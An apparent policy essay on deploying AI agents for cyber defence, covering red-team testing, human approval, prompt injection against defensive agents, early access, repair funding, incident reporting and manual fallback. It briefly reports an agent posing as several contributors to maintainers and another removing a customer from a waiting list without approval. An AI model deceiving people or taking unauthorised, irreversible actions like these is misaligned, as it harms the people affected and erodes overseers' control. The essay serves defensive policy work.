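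An organisation could test an agent by having it propose actions for people to carry out, and counting its mistakes. If analysts judge 300 proposed account lockouts in a row to be correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%. That record would be weak evidence of how the agent performs against an attacker who is trying to mislead it, so the organisation would also need a red-team test. Governments could require both tests before an agent gains write access to a critical system.

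### Human approval when attacks take minutes

Requiring a person to approve each action protects against a misled agent but slows the response. Zorz points out that when an intrusion goes from first foothold to data theft in minutes, a response that depends entirely on people is too slow. The agency warnings of late 2026 make such speed a practical concern.

Approving kinds of action before an attack avoids much of the conflict, because people still make the decision but have time to think about it. CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested. The Australian rule for autonomous actions also lets software take such steps itself. For example, a company might decide that software may lock any ordinary account for up to eight hours but may never disconnect the payroll server.

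Attackers could deliberately trigger the approved actions, so the approval should cap hourly lockouts and exempt any account needed for urgent care. Where a fixed rule can recognise the attack, that rule, rather than the agent, should lock the account, because hidden text can't change what a fixed rule does.

The joint guidance also proposes that several agents approve actions of moderate risk together. This is weaker than it sounds because prompt injections developed against a strong model often work on others too. If an attack has a 10% chance of misleading each agent, two agents would both be misled 1% of the time if they failed independently, but 5% of the time if half the attacks that misled the first also misled the second. The second check would be more valuable if it were based only on the proposed action and the importance of the machine it would affect, with no access to the attacker's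 text.

### Early access for defenders

The case for giving defenders a powerful model before everyone else depends on how long the head start lasts. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by IAPS, a think tank that favours the policy, cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. It also points out that within weeks of Mythos being announced, OpenAI released a model with nearly the same cyber capabilities.

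A company that repairs its own product could make good use of a three-month head start. It might spend one month finding the flaws and another writing and testing the patches, leaving a month for customers to install them. The Glasswing backlog shows that volunteer maintainers can't work on that schedule.

Governments therefore get most from early access by giving it to organisations that can fix software for many others. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests giving developers incentives to prioritise infrastructure operators, cloud companies, software makers and the firms that manage other organisations' security. This reaches small organisations indirectly, but it concentrates capability in companies that are attractive targets, as the recent attack on ConnectWise showed.

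Early access to AI helps defenders only if they use it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, an economic model published in August 2026, describes a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Early access gives the bank time to repair them, and liability for harm gives it a reason to hurry. But making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will also hurry, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the losses it prevents. This result holds when the bank starts with few exposed flaws, so it may not apply to a hospital with years of missed updates.

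The arguments against early access are that it favours well-connected organisations, that a recipient may leak the model, and that it gives governments power over who may defend themselves, as the June withdrawal showed. These are good reasons to publish the access criteria and allow appeals, but they don't seem strong enough to justify releasing every dangerous model to everybody on the same day.

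### Public money for repair

AI companies already pay for much of the search for flaws, so public money would add more by paying for repair.

Fixing the known backlog might be cheap. If each of the 4,458 unpatched reports from Anthropic took an engineer two days at $1,000 a day, the total would be about $9 million. At ten days each, it would be about $45 million. The numbers of days are guesses, and some of the reports are wrong or trivial, but even the higher figure is small for a national government.

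A maintainer has to trust a stranger's patch before accepting it, and funding alone can't create that trust. In AISI's July incident, an agent posed as several helpful contributors. Public funding would work better if it paid existing maintainers or supported known engineers who stay with a project for years. Hospitals and councils also need money for staff to install patches and to replace equipment that can no longer receive updates.

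An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that AI companies are filling a gap left by cuts at CISA, through projects such as Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet. The companies' gains from secure software and good publicity are limited, and nobody elected them to choose which infrastructure to protect first. This argument is persuasive, although the companies did start the work while the government was cutting back.

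The best objection to public funding is that it rewards software makers for selling insecure products. A speaker in *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, a discussion at the think tank AEI, compares protecting careless companies from lawsuits to letting people sin as long as they go to confession. Governments can meet this objection by paying to repair free software that volunteers maintain. Profitable companies would pay for their own repairs, and face some liability if they didn't. Governments can also raise minimum standards through the software they buy, and *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, includes federal purchases among its ways to do so.

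### Mandatory reporting of incidents involving agents

No one collects figures on how often agents fail or how often attackers use them. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches involving attackers' agents. Private companies are unlikely to volunteer a count of their own cases if the government won't publish one of its own.

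Minor incidents would be worth collecting too. An August 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. Hardly anyone was harmed, but an agent in a SOC that behaved the same way could close another team's investigation to free up resources.

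The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is a partial model. It requires makers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The rule probably would not cover an agent that overstepped its task with no attacker involved.

Reporting forms take up responders' time when they have least of it, and companies fear that a report will be used against them in court. In the United States, the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits if they share information about threats, but at the time of AEI's discussion Congress was still deciding whether to renew the act after a one-year extension. Zurier notes that the FBI says its new six-step Countershift programme is partly meant to streamline reporting. Experts also disagree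 about what form regulation should take. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, about a quarter wanted federal rules that apply to every sector, 31% wanted separate rules for each sector and 36% preferred a mixture.

A narrow rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report within a few days any case in which an agent took an unauthorised action or was manipulated by an attacker, even if it caused no loss, would be a good start. Once a year, the same operators would report how many agents they run and how many of those can change live systems, so that incident rates could be calculated. They would also have to log whether an agent or a person took each action.

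### Spare suppliers and manual fallback

Every organisation that relies on an agent needs a way to work without it. The Australian advice recommends that organisations test how defence continues when an AI tool fails, is compromised or gives unreliable answers. It also suggests asking vendors whether the customer can switch off the AI features separately, and whether the customer can move detection rules and workflows to another product.

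A security operations centre that works without its AI agent for one day each quarter gives up about 1% of the time the agent would have saved in a year. The larger expense is keeping enough staff to do the work without the agent, and managers under pressure to show savings will be tempted to cut those jobs. A government could require suppliers of critical services to run this drill, as it might require them to have a backup generator, and publish the share that pass.

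For many organisations, conventional detection rules and a few trained people will be a better backup than a contract with a second AI supplier. The second contract costs more and may be less useful, since one government order or one prompt injection could affect both suppliers.

### Defensive minimalism

Zorz reports that Florian Roth proposes "defensive minimalism" in response to agents that can examine even small organisations closely. This means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities that people need for their jobs.

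Suppose an organisation has 100 systems facing the internet, each with an independent 1% chance of being broken into during a year. The chance of at least one break-in that year is 63%. If the organisation removes 70 of those systems, the chance falls to 26%. The true improvement could be smaller, because attackers will concentrate on the remaining systems, or larger, because the systems removed may include forgotten ones, which tend to be the least protected.

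CISA gives similar advice on defending against attackers' AI agents. It tells organisations to limit what faces the internet, patch the riskiest flaws first, remove old sign-in methods, restrict permissions and divide networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. It also tells them to consider removing systems they can't patch promptly. These measures work against human attackers as well.

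Minimalism also makes a defender's own agents safer, because fewer public servers mean fewer places where an outsider can plant text for an agent to read. Connectors that nobody uses and agents doing tasks that nobody needs are worth removing for the same reason.

It is hard to know what there is to cut. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that inventories of the code running on an organisation's computers are "both really important and really hard". A few forgotten servers are still useful, so switching them off can break a service, much as a bad patch can. Read-only agents could help by comparing network traffic with the official list of machines. People could then disconnect the doubtful machines for a week before removing them for good.

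### Which policies depend on the answer

Some of these policies would be worthwhile even if nobody ever found out whether agents add weaknesses faster than they add strength. Governments should expand or scale back the others depending on the answer.

| Policy | If agents add strength faster | If agents add weakness faster |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink what is exposed | Do it | Do it sooner |
| Pay for repair | Do it, because agents will find more to fix | Do it, because attackers will find the same flaws |
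| Require incident reports | Do it, to learn where agents can safely do more | Do it, to learn where to withdraw them |
| Practise manual fallback | Do it, because reliance will grow | Do it, because failures will be more common |
| Begin with agents that read | Move on to acting once tests allow | Keep most agents read-only |
| Let agents contain attacks alone | Extend to more kinds of reversible action | Leave containment to fixed rules and people |
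| Give defenders early access | Widen it quickly | Limit it to those who can repair software for many |
| Build national-scale agents | Add automated repair in stages | Stop at scanning and sharing |

The first four policies reduce the harm from a successful attack or reveal how much harm there is. Governments have no reason to delay them while researchers debate whether attackers or defenders are gaining the advantage. In the survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of experts thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, and they also urged policymakers not to focus too much on AI's unique capabilities.

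The other four give agents, or the people who use them, more power. A government can limit the harm from a wrong decision here by expanding that power in steps it can reverse. For example, it can easily undo a decision to let agents lock accounts at ten agencies for six months, but not a decision to dismiss the night shift at all of them.

### Large agencies and small organisations

A well-funded agency can follow nearly all of this advice. It can commission red-team tests, keep analysts in practice and employ someone to question what its agents conclude. It also has the most to lose if an intruder takes over an agent. Its staff can already respond at night, which is a reasonably good alternative to an agent with write access, so the agent's extra benefit has to be large to justify the risk.

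A small organisation often has no alternative to automated defence. If its one IT employee works 40 hours a week, nobody is watching for the other 128 hours, or 76% of the week. The NCSC's advice to start small and plan for failure is right, but starting in office hours makes little sense for such an organisation. Automatically locking an ordinary office account overnight could be worthwhile even if the lock is sometimes a mistake, because the worst that usually happens is that a clerk is locked out in the morning. The same rule would be dangerous for a nurse's account in a small hospital that treats patients all night.

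Small organisations are also less able to notice when an agent goes wrong. R Street's *Assessing the Current State of AI-Cybersecurity Governance* says that limited resources and the burden of compliance make it harder for them to adopt AI efficiently. Few could run a red-team test, and one might need years to collect 300 proposed lockouts. They should generally not configure agents with write access themselves.

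Organisations that buy protection from a managed security provider can share the cost of skilled supervision. A provider with 1,000 clients can test an agent once for all of them, and can learn from an attack on one client what to look for at the others. It can also expose all 1,000 through one mistake. Governments could require such providers to keep clients' credentials separate, cap how many accounts an agent may change across all clients in an hour, and prove that they can work without the agent.

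Public help is most useful to small organisations when it requires no local staff. A national service that scans a council's public internet addresses, alerts it to forgotten servers it should switch off and blocks known malicious domains would work even if the council knew nothing about AI agents. These are among the more routine parts of Cyber Shield, and at least the scanning could expand without waiting for agents that repair systems on their own.
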